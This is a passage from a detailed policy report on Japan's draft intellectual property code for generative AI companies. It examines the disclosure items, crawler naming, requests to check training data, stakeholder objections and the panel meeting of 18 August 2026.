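| Training process | Training method | A paragraph on how the model learned to predict the next word |
| Training data | Kinds of data, including data for RAG; crawled, private, public and synthetic data | Text, images, audio and video, with a line on each source |
| Crawlers | Purpose, names, collection periods, other companies' crawlers | Names and starting dates |
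| Traceability of decisions | Records, people responsible, division of responsibility | A chief AI officer is responsible; company rules govern the records |

### Does the architecture help anyone?

Furukawa, speaking for the eleven startups on 23 April, used the sample answer on architecture to argue against the whole item. The Transformer is the design behind most current language models, and the LSTM is an older one that reads a text step by step. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Furukawa asked how many visitors to a company's website would know the difference, and how a model's being one or the other would matter for intellectual property. The startups had looked for an answer and found none. Furukawa also objected that such information is often confidential. The Japan Internet Providers Association (2026), which supported the aim of transparency, went further and called architecture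 and design specifications technical intellectual property.

These objections apply to different disclosures. The word "Transformer" is of little use to an illustrator because so many models share the design, and for the same reason it reveals no secrets to a competitor. A detailed specification could expose a secret, but the officials' sample does not include such a specification. One commenter wanted the code to state that a broad label such as "Transformer-based" or "diffusion model" was enough. Officials did not add this, though their own sample uses that kind of label.

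The request about licences from other companies is the more useful part of the item, because the answer can show whose model a product is built on. But the secretariat's only sample explanation, which is for this item, withholds the supplier's name. A company that copied this sample could refuse to publish a name that it may later be expected to give, under Principle 2, to someone preparing a lawsuit.

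In December, the Cabinet Office's item on training also asked for "parameter settings including inference process and decision basis", but the later draft dropped this request. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and publishing them would not tell an ordinary reader why a model gave a particular answer. The BSA's warning about attackers had also covered parameter settings. The Cabinet Office's August minutes do not explain the deletion, since Counsellor Fukuda told the panel only that officials had made slight changes to the list.

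Rights holders lost little from the change, because the sample answer on training is the same in both Japanese versions and never included a parameter setting. Its description of training would fit a great many language models. In it, a company states that its model learned to predict the next word from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the company then adjusted the model's answers using data on human preferences.

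Officials also shortened the sample on terms of use. In the Cabinet Office's December version, the imaginary company banned unlawful, violent and sexual uses, as well as uses related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Only the ban on unlawful uses remains. Officials may have removed the other bans because they had little to do with intellectual property.

### Can an outline identify a dataset?

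The newspapers' association wanted the code to cover articles that AI companies store for their systems to look up when answering, known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), as well as articles used for training. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) asked officials to clarify whether the code included RAG. In response, officials added RAG to the item on training data.

The addition of RAG is narrow. In the Cabinet Office's August draft, it appears in brackets after "kinds of data", so companies are most clearly asked for the kind of material they look up, not its source. The sample answer did not change, so a newspaper that suspects an AI search service of storing its articles could learn from such an answer only that the service uses text. The rest of the item covers data used for "training and validation, etc." (等), so it may also apply to RAG, but only if a company interprets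 "etc." to include it.

The recording industry's international federation, IFPI, wanted much more. In the opinion that Kusumoto read out on 23 April, it asked companies to publish:

- descriptive data about each item used for training;
- the web address each item came from, unless the company had used everything on the site;
- the date and time of collection;
- who was responsible for the operation.

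A commenter in the secretariat's digest complained that the phrase "matters related to" data was vague and that the samples would not let anyone identify a dataset. The newspapers also told the panel that rights holders needed to be able to identify the datasets used.

The complaint is right about most of the sample, which states that the company crawled the web but not which sites, and that it licensed private datasets but not from whom. However, the sample leaves blanks for the names of a public dataset and a data supplier. The public dataset's name is probably the most useful line for someone whose pictures are online, such as an illustrator, because they may be able to search the dataset. It does not help if the company collected its pictures directly.

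IFPI's list would give people more information, but it would be too detailed to count as an outline. The BSA told the panel that training uses billions of individual pieces of data. A company could publish a record of that size only as a searchable database, and nobody at the hearings worked out what that would cost. The drafters instead left questions about particular web addresses to Principles 2 and 3.

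Some commenters on the other side found even an outline expensive, and others could not tell how much they had to publish to comply. Another said companies could manage most items at the level of detail in the samples. Officials kept the phrase "matters related to" and the reference to the samples, but allowed companies to publish more. In practice this favours companies, because a company that publishes as little as the samples do can say it followed the government's example.

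### Naming the crawlers

A crawler normally sends a name, called a user agent, when it requests a page, and the rules in a website's robots.txt file refer to crawlers by these names. A publisher that does not know the name of an AI company's crawler cannot write a rule for it. The publisher can block every crawler it does not recognise, but this may shut out harmless ones. The newspapers, which had complained of hidden names, also welcomed the request that AI companies name crawlers run by other companies, because some businesses specialise in collecting data for others.

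One commenter objected that publishing a crawler's name would let website owners see who had taken which data, and that confidential information would leak if the owners made this public. On 21 April, Tatsuhiro Ueno pointed out that companies already publish the names of many search crawlers, so website owners can see what those crawlers collect, and asked whether search companies had the same problem with trade secrets. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the BSA replied that it was still checking with its members what they could disclose, and it declined to give a clear answer.

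The objection is weak for a company that crawls the web broadly, because each website owner sees only the visits to its own site, and a competitor would need records from a great many owners to reconstruct the company's data. The objection is stronger for a company that collects from a few specialist sites, since those visits could reveal a product it is planning. Such a company could use the code's general protection for trade secrets instead of asking for the item's removal.

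A published list of crawler names gives newspapers a company statement to compare with their own evidence. The list will not stop the company from using a disguised crawler, but a newspaper that traces an unlisted crawler to the company can show that the list was incomplete.

### The nine safeguards

In the second half of Principle 1, companies report on nine safeguards.

| Safeguard | Sample answer |
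|---|---|
| Principles for protecting intellectual property, with clear responsibility and a yearly review | A department applies the principles and publishes its review |
| No infringement when using data | A checking process for training and a clause in the terms of use |
| Crawlers that obey paywalls and robots.txt | The company's crawlers obey both |
| Training logs kept for a certain period | Logs kept "for the duration of use" |
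| Efforts to avoid pirate sites | Exclusions based on information from public bodies, and contact with rights holders' groups |
| Technical measures against infringing output | An output filter |
| Watermarks or other proof of a file's origin | Both watermarks and C2PA, a standard for recording origin |
| Warnings to users not to use infringing output | A clause in the terms of use |
| A contact point for rights holders | A contact page and records of correspondence |

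This half asks companies to disclose their "status of response" (対応状況) to each item, which is looser than Furukawa's reading of it as a request to adopt all nine measures and then publish the details. A company that ignores robots.txt and says so has arguably met the request, and its disclosure would still give rights holders the kind of plain statement that Atsushi Okada had wanted in October. But every sample answer describes a company that has the safeguard, so a company without one has no example to follow.

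JIPA wanted to soften the second item. It argued that infringement is often hard to judge, so companies should promise only to take what measures they can, and that a company should get some credit if it can show that its use falls within Article 30-4. Officials left the item unchanged. The sample is narrower than the item, however. In the sample, the company checks that training does not infringe the rights of "other companies" (他社), while the code refers to "others" (他者). The two Japanese words sound the same, so this is probably a typing error, but read literally, the sample leaves out individuals such as freelance illustrators.

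### Robots.txt, search and training

The Japanese August draft asks companies to work towards using crawlers that obey other people's paywalls and robots.txt files. The Cabinet Office's English version mistranslates this item. It tells companies to "implement measures such as access restrictions via paywalls", which suggests that AI developers should put their own websites behind paywalls. The August wording is a little firmer on paywalls than the December wording, in which the Cabinet Office asked companies to "respect" (尊重) paywalls and to obey only machine-readable instructions.

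Yoshiyuki Tamura raised two problems with this item in April. First, some crawlers use the same control for ordinary search and for AI training, so a newspaper cannot let them index its articles for search without also allowing AI training. Tamura thought the code could address this explicitly. Second, "machine-readable instructions such as robots.txt" could mean any format a website owner invents, and a crawler cannot obey them all. Tamura suggested limiting the phrase to standardised formats.

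The final text does neither, but it asks companies to publish their measures for each user agent, so a newspaper can at least find out whether a company uses separate crawlers for search and training. If the company uses one crawler for both, the newspaper still has to choose between appearing in search results and staying out of the training data.

According to the BSA, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, was discussing a new tool that would let owners refuse AI training more clearly than robots.txt does. Rights holders from publishing, music, film and software were taking part. The BSA cited these talks as a reason not to rush into rules that might conflict with their outcome. The talks also support Tamura's first point, since a new tool would be less necessary if robots.txt already made the distinction well. Because the code says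 "such as", a future standard could fit under the item without an amendment.

### Pirate sites

The item on pirate sites asks companies to try to avoid crawling them. IFPI wanted the code to say explicitly that crawling such sites was not acceptable. JIPA asked public bodies to compile information on which sites to avoid and share it with companies, which it thought would also help rights holders.

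The company in the sample disclosure excludes pirate sites that public bodies have told it about, and tries to learn of others from rights holders' groups. But the code does not assign any public body to keep a list of these sites. Until a public body does so, a company can truthfully copy the sample and exclude very few sites.

Even a good list would miss much of the infringing material. The commercial broadcasters had published a survey in March on illegal uploads and advertising, and told the panel that large quantities of infringing content were also on major platforms, social media and ordinary websites. They wanted companies to exclude this content from training as well. Because the same platforms carry lawful videos, a company would have to identify individual uploads rather than block whole sites. The item covers "pirate sites, etc.", and nobody explained what the "etc." includes.

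### Records of decisions and training

The item on decisions alarmed companies more than its sample warrants. In the Japanese text, it covers decisions made while a company develops, provides or uses an AI system, and how far the company can trace them afterwards. The English version refers to "content that can be made traceable", which a reader could take to mean the system's output. Commenters objected that approval documents and minutes of customer meetings were nearly always trade secrets. The item also prompted JEITA's concern about changes to companies' internal procedures.

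The company in the sample publishes no minutes or approval documents. It gives the title of the person responsible and says that it documents its work under its own rules. This should reassure JEITA, but it is of little use to rights holders, who cannot see the rules and learn only that they exist.

Training logs matter more, since a company without them may be unable to check later what it used. The code asks companies to keep them for "a certain period" but doesn't give a number. The Recording Industry Association of Japan had asked for specific rules on how companies should record training data, how often and for how long. One commenter preferred to set the period according to risk, based on factors such as how much harm a system could do and whether somebody might need the logs as evidence. The code quotes a passage from the AI Guidelines for Business that takes a similar approach and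 mentions proof of liability for damages as one consideration.

The secretariat's sample, "for the duration of use", is a poor guide to how long logs should be kept. It doesn't specify what is being used, but most naturally refers to the model. A company that often replaces its models could then delete a model's logs soon after withdrawing it, before an author who found a suspicious picture a year later had finished preparing a claim.

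### Filters and watermarks

The code calls for technical measures against infringing output "to the greatest extent possible". IFPI wanted an obligation to use effective measures, and another commenter wanted developers to build AI that users could not misuse. Officials kept the softer wording, which originated in an objection Koji Okumura raised in December. The sample disclosure states only that the company has a filter. The system that CODA tested with different prompts for Doraemon could also have had a filter, so a useful disclosure would also describe how the company tests its filter.

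Watermarks were more controversial. One commenter wanted to delete the item because watermarks and C2PA were still developing, easy to remove and not widely used. Yosuke Okada still had similar doubts in August. The broadcasters wanted to keep the item, both to protect intellectual property and to defend against fake news footage, and the recording industry wanted the code to mention labels on AI-generated content. The item stayed, again with the words "to the greatest extent possible".

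That qualification answers much of the objection, because a company can report that it tried a method and found it unreliable. However, the item helps broadcasters more than illustrators, because a watermark can show that a video came from an AI system but does not identify the works the system learned from. A missing watermark also does not prove that footage is real, since someone may have removed the mark.

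### "For the time being"

In August, officials added a sentence expressing hope for internationally consistent transparency. It sets no end date for "for the time being" (当面), so Principle 1 will not lapse by itself. It also leaves the work to "stakeholders", without committing the government to negotiate anything. The sentence concerns only training data. If companies and rights holders agreed on an international format, that format could replace the items on datasets and perhaps crawlers, but the sentence leaves unclear what would happen to the items on architecture, decisions and the nine safeguards.

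Companies and supporters of greater disclosure could both welcome an international format while expecting different results. Companies could hope for a single international report. A commenter who favoured more disclosure said that datasets were already becoming more transparent abroad and that Japan should not fall behind. Companies might therefore be asked to disclose less under an international format than under Principle 1, or considerably more.

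## Requests to check whether particular works were used in training

An artist may learn from a company's outline under Principle 1 that the company crawled the web, but not whether its crawler visited the artist's own website. Under Principles 2 and 3, a person can submit a request naming a web address or similar item, which the drafters call reference information (対照情報), and the company answers whether its training data includes it.

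The conditions below come from the Cabinet Office's English version.

| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Someone who is in, or preparing for, a lawsuit, mediation or other legal proceedings to protect their own rights, or that person's lawyer | Someone who has generated content with the company's system or service |
| What they show about themselves | Sufficient reasons to believe that they fit this description | The generated content and the prompt that produced it |
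| What they name | The web address they want the company to check | A web address where identical or similar content appears |
| What else they state | The purpose of the request and the reason for asking about that address | The same |
| What they pledge | Not to use the answer for any other purpose | The same, and not to use it in a lawsuit, mediation or similar proceedings |
| What the company answers | Whether its training and validation data includes the address | The same |
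| If a service provider cannot answer | It names the developer of the model it uses | The same |

The company has to check only information that it can easily access and verify. It may charge a fee or cap the number of requests in a given period, but should not do so in a way that makes people give up. The code specifies no amounts and no fixed deadline, only that the company should answer promptly and within a reasonable time.

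Some commenters wanted firmer rules. One warned that fees and caps would hurt the weakest rights holders most, and asked for low fees or exemptions for individual creators. Another wanted the government to lead work on standard figures. IFPI, the international recording federation, asked the drafters to prohibit fees and caps. Officials kept the general warning, so an illustrator may not know what a request costs until the company publishes its policy.

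The English version twice confuses the company with the person asking. It has "the requesting party" name the model's developer, but in the Cabinet Office's August draft in Japanese, that is the job of the service provider that received the request. The English also has the "requesting" AI business give grounds for its own status, but in the Japanese, the person asking has to give the company those grounds.

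### An artist and an AI user

The drafters included one typical case for each principle. In the first, an artist who has posted pictures on website A finds an AI-generated image identical or similar to one of them. The artist sends the AI company the address of the page with the picture, along with the reasons and pledge that Principle 2 requires, and can then ask about website A's domain. The company answers whether its crawler targeted that domain, or whether the domain was a source of training data it got from somebody else.

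In the second case, a user generates an image with service A and finds an identical or similar image on website B. The user again asks the provider whether the website's domain was a source of training data, and sends the generated image, the prompt, the intended use of the image and the web address of the matching image. If the provider uses another developer's model and cannot answer, it gives the user that developer's name.

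In both cases the company looks up a website rather than searching its data for similar works, which limits what its answer can prove. If a fan copied the artist's picture to another site and the company crawled only that site, the company can truthfully answer "no" about website A even though it trained on the picture. If the artist posts on a platform with millions of pictures, a "yes" about the platform's domain does not show that the crawler reached the artist's page. A newspaper with its own domain will therefore learn more from an answer than an illustrator who shares a domain with others.

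Several rights holders had asked for a broader question. CODA, the anti-piracy body, told the panel on 21 April that a web address should only identify the work, and that companies should check whether their data contained videos or other material that included the work. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the newspapers' association also wanted to ask about specified content. IFPI wanted rights holders to be able to obtain complete records of the training data, and asked officials to remove the restriction to easily accessible information.

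CODA had suggested a note to make its reading explicit. In August, officials added a footnote to each principle, but with the opposite meaning. The footnote to Principle 2 ruled out asking whether the work itself was among the material crawled. At the 18 August meeting, Koji Okumura said he took this to mean that companies would check only for the reference information, and officials confirmed it. He thought readers might struggle with the footnotes and suggested stating the contrast directly. The final English version excludes questions "beyond the scope of" the reference information, which is somewhat clearer.

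### Why proof of reliance matters

Under Japanese copyright law, a picture infringes only if it is similar to an earlier work and its maker relied on that work. Two illustrators who independently draw the same cat therefore do not infringe each other's copyright. When a person draws the second cat, a court can examine whether they had seen the first. Someone who generates the picture with a prompt may never have seen the earlier work, in which case it matters whether the developer trained the model on it.

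An artist can use an answer under Principle 2 to show that the company collected material from the artist's site, but not that the picture remained after later filtering or affected the output. CODA said that creators find it extremely difficult to prove that a company trained on their work or that an output relied on it. The book publishers made a similar point on 23 April and wanted courts to infer infringement more readily.

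The law professor Yoshiyuki Tamura thought courts already did much of this. According to Tamura, they infer reliance when a later work resembles an earlier one more than it needs to, and the accused must then show that they created it independently. Tamura noted that these decisions did not involve AI. If courts apply the same approach to AI, an artist who finds a generated image nearly identical to their own has most of the proof they need without asking anyone about training data.

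Tamura saw little need for Principle 3, because a model may have learned from many pictures of Doraemon and nobody can tell which of them led to a particular output. Asking about one web address would therefore be almost pointless. Tamura considered Principle 2 more useful, because some evidence of access to the work strengthens the inference that the output relied on it.

JEITA, the electronics industry association, used the same case law against both principles. It pointed out that the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance also recognises the inference, and doubted that making it somewhat stronger would justify the burden on companies. This argument is good when the AI image is nearly a copy, but weaker when the resemblance is looser or the subject is common, because the accused can plausibly claim coincidence. A little-known illustrator who draws cats therefore needs evidence of access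 more than the owner of Doraemon does.

Training records can also help a company defend itself. Tamura said a company could, for example, show that it had stopped collecting data before the artist's picture appeared, or that it had used only certain datasets. JEITA accepted that a company denying reliance would have to produce some data of its own. Keeping no records saves money, but it may leave a company with no evidence to rebut the inference.

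### What Principle 3 adds

Furukawa, the lawyer speaking for eleven AI startups, could not think of anyone who would use Principle 3. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 23 April, Furukawa said that a user who notices a resemblance will not use the image, since similarity is enough to start a dispute. One commenter made the same point but allowed that a few users might publish because they believed there was no reliance. JEITA asked why companies should pay for the check when users benefit from the image.

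Another commenter thought the principle would help users avoid accidental infringement and publish with confidence. The answer to a request can give them only limited confidence, because a "no" doesn't rule out training on a copy from another site, and a "yes" gives them a reason to do what Furukawa expected them to do anyway.

Tatsuhiro Ueno noticed a more serious gap, affecting users who publish an image and then receive a warning from an artist. Furukawa had suggested that Principle 2 dealt with such disputes, but Ueno pointed out that it is for people asserting their own rights, not for people accused of infringement. Furukawa agreed, and explained that the accused could sue for a declaration that there was no infringement and use the court's procedures for obtaining information. Such a user can still ask under Principle 3, but must promise not to use the answer in court.

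One commenter asked whether that promise required users to keep quiet in court if an answer led them to pirated copies, leaked documents or child sexual abuse material. Officials left the promise in the code, presumably because members had said in December that they feared rights holders would pose as users. They also added a general statement that the code does not restrict other legal procedures. A user may therefore still be able to start a case with evidence from elsewhere, but not with the company's answer.

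The publishers wanted to keep both principles to help establish infringement. The commercial broadcasters broadly supported both, saying that a rights holder considering a lawsuit needs to know whether a company used its content, and that requests should not be too burdensome to make. They also wanted officials to amend the principles if companies responded poorly. The arguments about litigation are good reasons to keep Principle 2, but they hardly apply to Principle 3, because answers given under it cannot be used in court. The Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) suggested a tidier solution: confine Principle 3 to protecting users and consider merging it with Principle 2. Officials kept the two separate.

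### "Impossible" or difficult?

The software industry's main technical objection was that a model does not store its training data. In its January comment, the BSA explained that training turns billions of pieces of data into numbers and analyses the patterns among them. It said that the model contains only those patterns, so nobody can trace an output back to a single web address. The BSA added that one address has very little influence on the model as a whole, and that any resemblance to a work is more likely to come from features common to many sources, such as those of a famous character.

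On 21 April, Atsushi Okada asked whether answering requests under Principle 2 was impossible, difficult, or manageable in some cases. The BSA had called the checks technically unfeasible, but had also said that models do not "necessarily" store their data, which suggested to Okada that some companies could do the checks. A comment in the secretariat's digest called the same task "very difficult".

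The BSA apologised for the confusing wording and repeated that tracing an output to an address was impossible, because the model does not keep the data. It then argued that courts should decide infringement by examining the output, including how the user made it. Okumura asked whether information about training could at least support that examination. The BSA replied that tracing the source this way was impossible and pointless.

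In the code's examples, the artist and the user ask where the company got its training data. The BSA's description of models is a good answer to a different question, which is what picture produced an output. A company could keep a list of websites or the collected files separately from the model, but the BSA did not say whether its members did so, which left Okada's question largely unanswered.

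### What an ordinary crawler leaves behind

Furukawa's technical objection was more relevant, because it concerned companies' records and not the model itself. Furukawa described how a developer typically collects a newspaper's articles:

1. The developer gives the crawler the address of the newspaper's front page.
2. The crawler follows links from there and downloads the pages it finds.
3. The developer deletes pages that are not articles, which can be half of what the crawler downloaded.
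4. The developer trains the model on the rest.

The developer therefore has a list of front pages but not of individual articles. Furukawa knew of no ordinary crawler that automatically logs every address. A developer could write a program to do so, but the program would also have to link each address to the downloaded content and record which pages were later deleted. The content at an address can also change. When Tatsuhiro Ueno asked about speed and data volume, Furukawa said that storage would be expensive and that the system might be too slow to use. For past crawls without logs, a developer could truthfully answer only "unknown".

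Furukawa had already conceded, in reply to Atsushi Okada, that a company could technically say whether it had given its crawler a particular top domain, although it might regard the answer as confidential know-how. Both examples in the code are requests about a domain, so Furukawa's objection, though convincing for requests about individual pages, is much less convincing for them.

It does not cover every way of collecting data. A crawler that moves from site to site may start from a list that omits most of the sites it eventually visits, and a company that buys data depends on its supplier's records. Tamura suggested that such companies could give approximate answers. One might say it collects from the web generally and so probably has the site's pages, while another might give the date it stopped collecting. Furukawa thought companies could often do this, leaving aside confidentiality and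 the risk of too many requests. But an answer of "probably" is poor evidence that a company had access to a particular artist's work if the company would give the same answer about almost any website.

JEITA, which rejected both principles at any level of detail, said that even a limited duty would require a web page for each model and staff to handle requests. One commenter asked for a sentence in the code allowing companies to answer "unknown" if they had no logs or if checking would be very expensive. Officials did not add it, but a company can reach a similar result by relying on the limit to easily accessible information or by explaining that an answer is technically impossible.

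### Who judges a request

A company also has to decide whether the person asking is entitled to an answer. Furukawa said that startups often have no legally trained staff and could not reasonably be expected to determine who owned a copyright. They might also have to decide whether a requester needed the information, for instance when the similarity was so obvious that no further evidence was necessary.

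Tamura asked whether companies could take a relaxed approach and refuse only people who were very unlikely to be rights holders. Furukawa thought they could not, because a conscientious company would ask for evidence of ownership, and accepting one person as the owner would imply that another was not.

A mistake under Principle 2 usually means only that the wrong person learns that a website was on a crawling list. That does not justify this caution, which would make sense if the company were paying for a licence and might pay the wrong person. The code also requires less of the company than Furukawa feared. The requester must give the company sufficient reason to believe that legal action is under way or being prepared, and must explain the interest in the address, but the company does not have to decide ownership or whether a court would need the evidence. Many requests at once could still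 overwhelm a small company, but that is a better argument for caps than for deleting the principle.

### Court procedures and the Perplexity lawsuits

Opponents of Principle 2 also argued that Japanese law already gives rights holders ways to obtain evidence. A party to a lawsuit can send the other side written questions under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure and apply for a court order to produce a document under Article 221. The drafters mention both methods. Their December draft described them as for use after filing a lawsuit, but they later removed that qualification. One commenter pointed out that claimants can also send questions before a lawsuit and lawyers can make inquiries through their bar association under Article 23 of the Attorney Act.

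Furukawa preferred these procedures because a court or bar association decides whether a request is justified, and the company then only has to provide the information. The BSA warned that Principle 2 would bypass the courts and encourage speculative claims. In its opinion of 20 August, the BSA added that requests could weaken a developer's defence before anyone had established that the claim was valid.

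The best evidence on the other side came from the newspapers' association, whose members had sued Perplexity. Most of the burden it described fell before the lawsuits began, when Articles 163 and 221 were of no use. A publisher can use pre-suit questions and bar association inquiries earlier, but it must first work out which company to approach. Under Principle 2, the publisher could send similar requests to several suspected companies for less money than investigating each one. The association therefore wanted "preparing" for legal proceedings to include the stage when a rights holder is still considering them.

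The Perplexity lawsuits also give some support to Furukawa, who had argued that copyright owners around the world can sue without such disclosure. Three Japanese newspapers did so, but they are among the country's largest, and their ability to afford a lawsuit is little evidence that an illustrator could. The publishers told the panel that many individual rights holders give up.

Principle 2 might not have covered the newspapers' main question. Perplexity runs an AI search service, so a publisher may care less about training than about the articles the service looks up when it answers. Officials added this use, RAG, to Principle 1 but not to Principle 2. The August draft of Principle 2 has the same vague "etc." after "training and validation" as Principle 1, but a newspaper would have to argue that "etc." includes a store of articles.

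Furukawa also had a more theoretical objection. Because Article 30-4 permits most training, Furukawa said, copyrighted works have no more protection at that stage than camera footage or measurements, and their owners should not get a special way to ask about them. The argument is persuasive if an artist is complaining about training, but the artist in the code's example is complaining about an output, which Article 30-4 does not excuse, and asks whether the work was used in training because that would be evidence of reliance.

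The BSA's August opinion also compared the code with California's Assembly Bill 412, which would have made developers disclose, at a copyright owner's request, which works they had used to train a model. According to the BSA, the secretariat had been following the bill, but California's legislature had recently concluded that it was unfit to pass because nobody had adequately analysed its effect on the state's economy. The BSA asked Japan not to rush into applying its own code for similar reasons. The comparison is loose because the code, unlike the bill, creates no legal duty. The complaint about missing analysis is fairer, since nobody at the April hearings estimated the cost of answering requests.

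### The August changes to both principles

In the Cabinet Office's December draft, Principle 2 was not tied to particular kinds of work and was open to anyone preparing legal action over their own "rights or legally protected interests". Officials later copied in a list from Principle 3 that names films, music, theatre, literature, photographs, manga, animation and computer games. The list also covers other material made of text, images, sound or movement, and programs that deliver such material. Counsellor Fukuda told the panel that the list made clear that Principle 2 was about intellectual property.

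The list covers most of the groups that spoke in April. It does not name news articles, but they consist of text. The Recording Industry Association of Japan had also wanted the code to mention related rights, such as people's rights in their own likeness. Officials did not add these rights, though a singer whose voice an AI system imitates could try to rely on "legally protected interests".

Tamura noticed that "program" was the only item on the list with its own definition, which required a set of instructions that together produce a result. Tamura said a program with a bug might not produce the result but could still infringe somebody's rights. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 18 August, officials had taken the definition from a 2004 law on promoting content and were willing to consider removing it. The definition does not appear in the final English version.

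Officials also wrote into Principles 2 and 3 that the present version was incomplete, and that some companies might be unable to deal with certain matters because of their services or other circumstances. The English version refers to "this set of principles", which could seem to include Principle 1, but the Japanese draft has "this principle" (本原則), and the sentence appears only under Principles 2 and 3. Both companies asking for leniency and rights holders asking for something stronger can cite it. The December draft had left open how to treat the two principles, and officials then kept both and postponed the harder decisions.

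### Asking a likely defendant

None of these changes gives a company much reason to answer someone who may sue it. JIPA raised this problem in April, and a commenter thought it hopeless to expect companies to volunteer information that could harm them. The code partly allows for this by letting a company that would be the opposing party decide how to respond in light of its legal strategy. The Japanese version of the August draft has this passage only under Principle 2, because answers under Principle 3 cannot be used in court. The English version still has it under both principles.

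At the August meeting, Atsushi Okada still doubted that companies would respond voluntarily when they were in a dispute or about to enter one, and asked officials to review the code often and update it promptly.

Officials replied that the AI company would not always be the defendant. An artist might sue the person who published an AI image and need information from the company whose system produced it. Principle 2 could help in such a case, because Article 163 covers only questions between the parties to a lawsuit. The artist's pledge not to use the answer for other purposes might also reassure the company, although the code sets no penalty for breaking it. Officials added that some AI companies in foreign lawsuits had disclosed information without discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, but they did not name the companies.

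They hoped that companies and rights holders would handle requests constructively outside the courts. They said the government might also have to consider legislation, depending on how companies responded, but did not say how many refusals would make it necessary.

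## The online meeting of 18 August 2026

The secretariat had scheduled the panel's thirteenth meeting for 10:00 to 12:00, but according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, it ran from 10:00 to 11:00. The draft code was the only business. Eight of the thirteen members took part, and all eight spoke.

The public could watch the meeting but could not record it or take screenshots. Counsellor Fukuda showed the draft on screen and told observers at the end that the papers might not be on the government's website yet but should appear by noon. Observers may therefore not have had a copy of their own while the panel discussed footnotes and page numbers.

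### The five absent members

Naoaki Okazaki, Yohei Sadoshima, Taro Nakahara, Kensaku Fukui and Masaaki Fukuda were absent. In December the secretariat had expected every member to attend at least part of the meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of that day. Okazaki, Sadoshima and Taro Nakahara had also missed the 23 April hearing, according to its minutes, so they had not heard the publishers, record companies or AI startups in person.

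The absences meant that nobody was there to argue for some views. Among the absent members, Fukui had argued most persistently for minimum legal duties, Taro Nakahara had wanted the text to keep legislation possible, and Sadoshima was the only panel member whose business represents creators. Masaaki Fukuda, one of the three members who spoke for AI companies, was also absent, but the other two, Yosuke Okada and Kiyoshi Shin, attended. Sadoshima had sent a written comment when he missed the October meeting, but the August minutes mention none from any absent member.

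The result might have been the same if Fukui had attended. He had wanted a law in addition to the code, but could have accepted the code as a first step. However, the panel would probably have spent longer discussing what the government should do if companies ignored the code.

### Members' verdicts

Fukuda went through the fourteen-page draft in order, skipping the changes to the sample disclosures and the passages under Principle 3 that repeated Principle 2. Members then asked mostly about the clauses on who falls outside the code, what counts as an explanation, and what a person may ask a company to check. Four also gave an opinion on the whole draft.

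Toshiko Takenaka supported the revised draft most plainly. She praised its clearer definition of the companies covered and its protection of trade secrets, and said these changes had removed worries raised by the industry associations JEITA and JIPA. She said anything still unclear could be settled in practice. However, the changes did not resolve all of JEITA's objections, since it had also rejected Principles 2 and 3 at any level of detail, and both remained in the draft.

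Yosuke Okada called the result very positive overall and said that AI companies would find it easier to follow than the earlier versions. By contrast, in December he had expected an ordinary AI business to find the text quite hard to follow, and in April a lawyer from his company, ABEJA, had opposed most of it on behalf of eleven startups. ABEJA filed on the first day, 26 October, but declined to answer requests about individual web addresses, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*. The code may have been easier to accept partly because a company could accept it and still refuse the request it disliked most.

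Okada's concern about government tenders and stock-exchange listing reviews was that people might insist on compliance until it defeated the purpose. This is a real danger for a comply-or-explain code. If an official scoring bids gives points for following a principle but none for a good explanation, explaining is no longer an equal alternative, and a startup that needs the contract cannot risk choosing it.

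Koji Okumura saw the code as a starting point for dialogue. As AI spreads through society, he said, companies will have to talk to the people it affects, which requires sharing information. But the field is so new that neither side knows what to ask for or what to provide. He said the code could serve as a guide, after first calling it a standard and deciding that the word was too strong. He expected a good deal of trial and error, with small improvements. This was consistent with his warning in October against designing disclosure around lawsuits.

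Atsushi Okada was more reserved, though he accepted that taking a first step mattered and that no code could be complete at the start. He had doubts about Principle 2, so he asked officials to check often how the code was working, what they had learned and what had gone wrong. He also wondered how precisely a document without legal force needed to define its exceptions. Since the drafters had chosen to go into detail, he expected companies to send in questions and suggested publishing the answers that would be useful to others.

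The remaining three, apart from the chair, raised only specific points. Yoshiyuki Tamura and Tatsuhiro Ueno questioned the logic of the exemptions. Shin, speaking for startups, asked about cost and whether an "ecosystem" would develop around the rules, presumably meaning services that would reduce the work for small companies. Officials agreed that it might, and added that the wider ecosystem included returning money to rights holders, which was the closest anyone came to discussing payment that morning.

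### A remark about legislation

The minutes label most of the officials' replies only "secretariat", so readers cannot tell how senior the speaker was. This matters most for the reply that legislation might become necessary, which an official gave in response to Atsushi Okada's remark that soft law was not the final form of policy in this area.

This reply almost certainly came from Director-General Nakahara, because Ueno later attributed its point about the exemptions to "the director-general". It was the most direct statement about legislation at the meeting, and it came from the most senior official who spoke.

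### What the panel approved

When nobody had anything to add, Toshiya Watanabe, the chair, asked members to approve the "direction" (方向性) of the draft and leave the remaining work to him. Members answered "no objection". There was no vote, and Watanabe did not ask members to endorse each clause.

The second half of this arrangement is called 座長預かり in Japanese, literally "in the chair's keeping", which means that the chair settles what is left with the officials, without another meeting. Members had agreed to something similar in December, and the secretariat then made large revisions, limiting the whole code to generative AI and cutting back Principle 2. The work Watanabe described in August was smaller, consisting of corrections to the wording and a set of frequently asked questions.

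Jiji Press's phrase "broadly approved" is a fair description. Members could agree to the direction and still dislike parts of the text, as Tamura did with the exemption for low-risk systems. The panel is advisory, so the government still had to adopt the code.

Watanabe attached four requests to the approval.

| Request | Where it came from | What officials had said |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the wording, including the footnotes | Tamura on the definition of "program"; Okumura on the footnotes and layout | They would consider deleting the definition, were open to suggestions on the footnotes and would correct the layout |
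| Prepare answers to frequently asked questions, including those raised that day | Atsushi Okada and Okumura | They would work on it |
| Consider more sample explanations | Okumura, who had found only one | They could not easily add any at once |
| Expect to revise the code as circumstances change | Atsushi Okada and Okumura | They would keep it under constant review |

Okumura noticed a small layout problem. Principles 2 and 3 contain almost the same guidance, but the drafters had divided it into bullet points differently. A company lawyer reading the document closely might look for a reason behind the difference. Officials admitted that they had not checked carefully enough.

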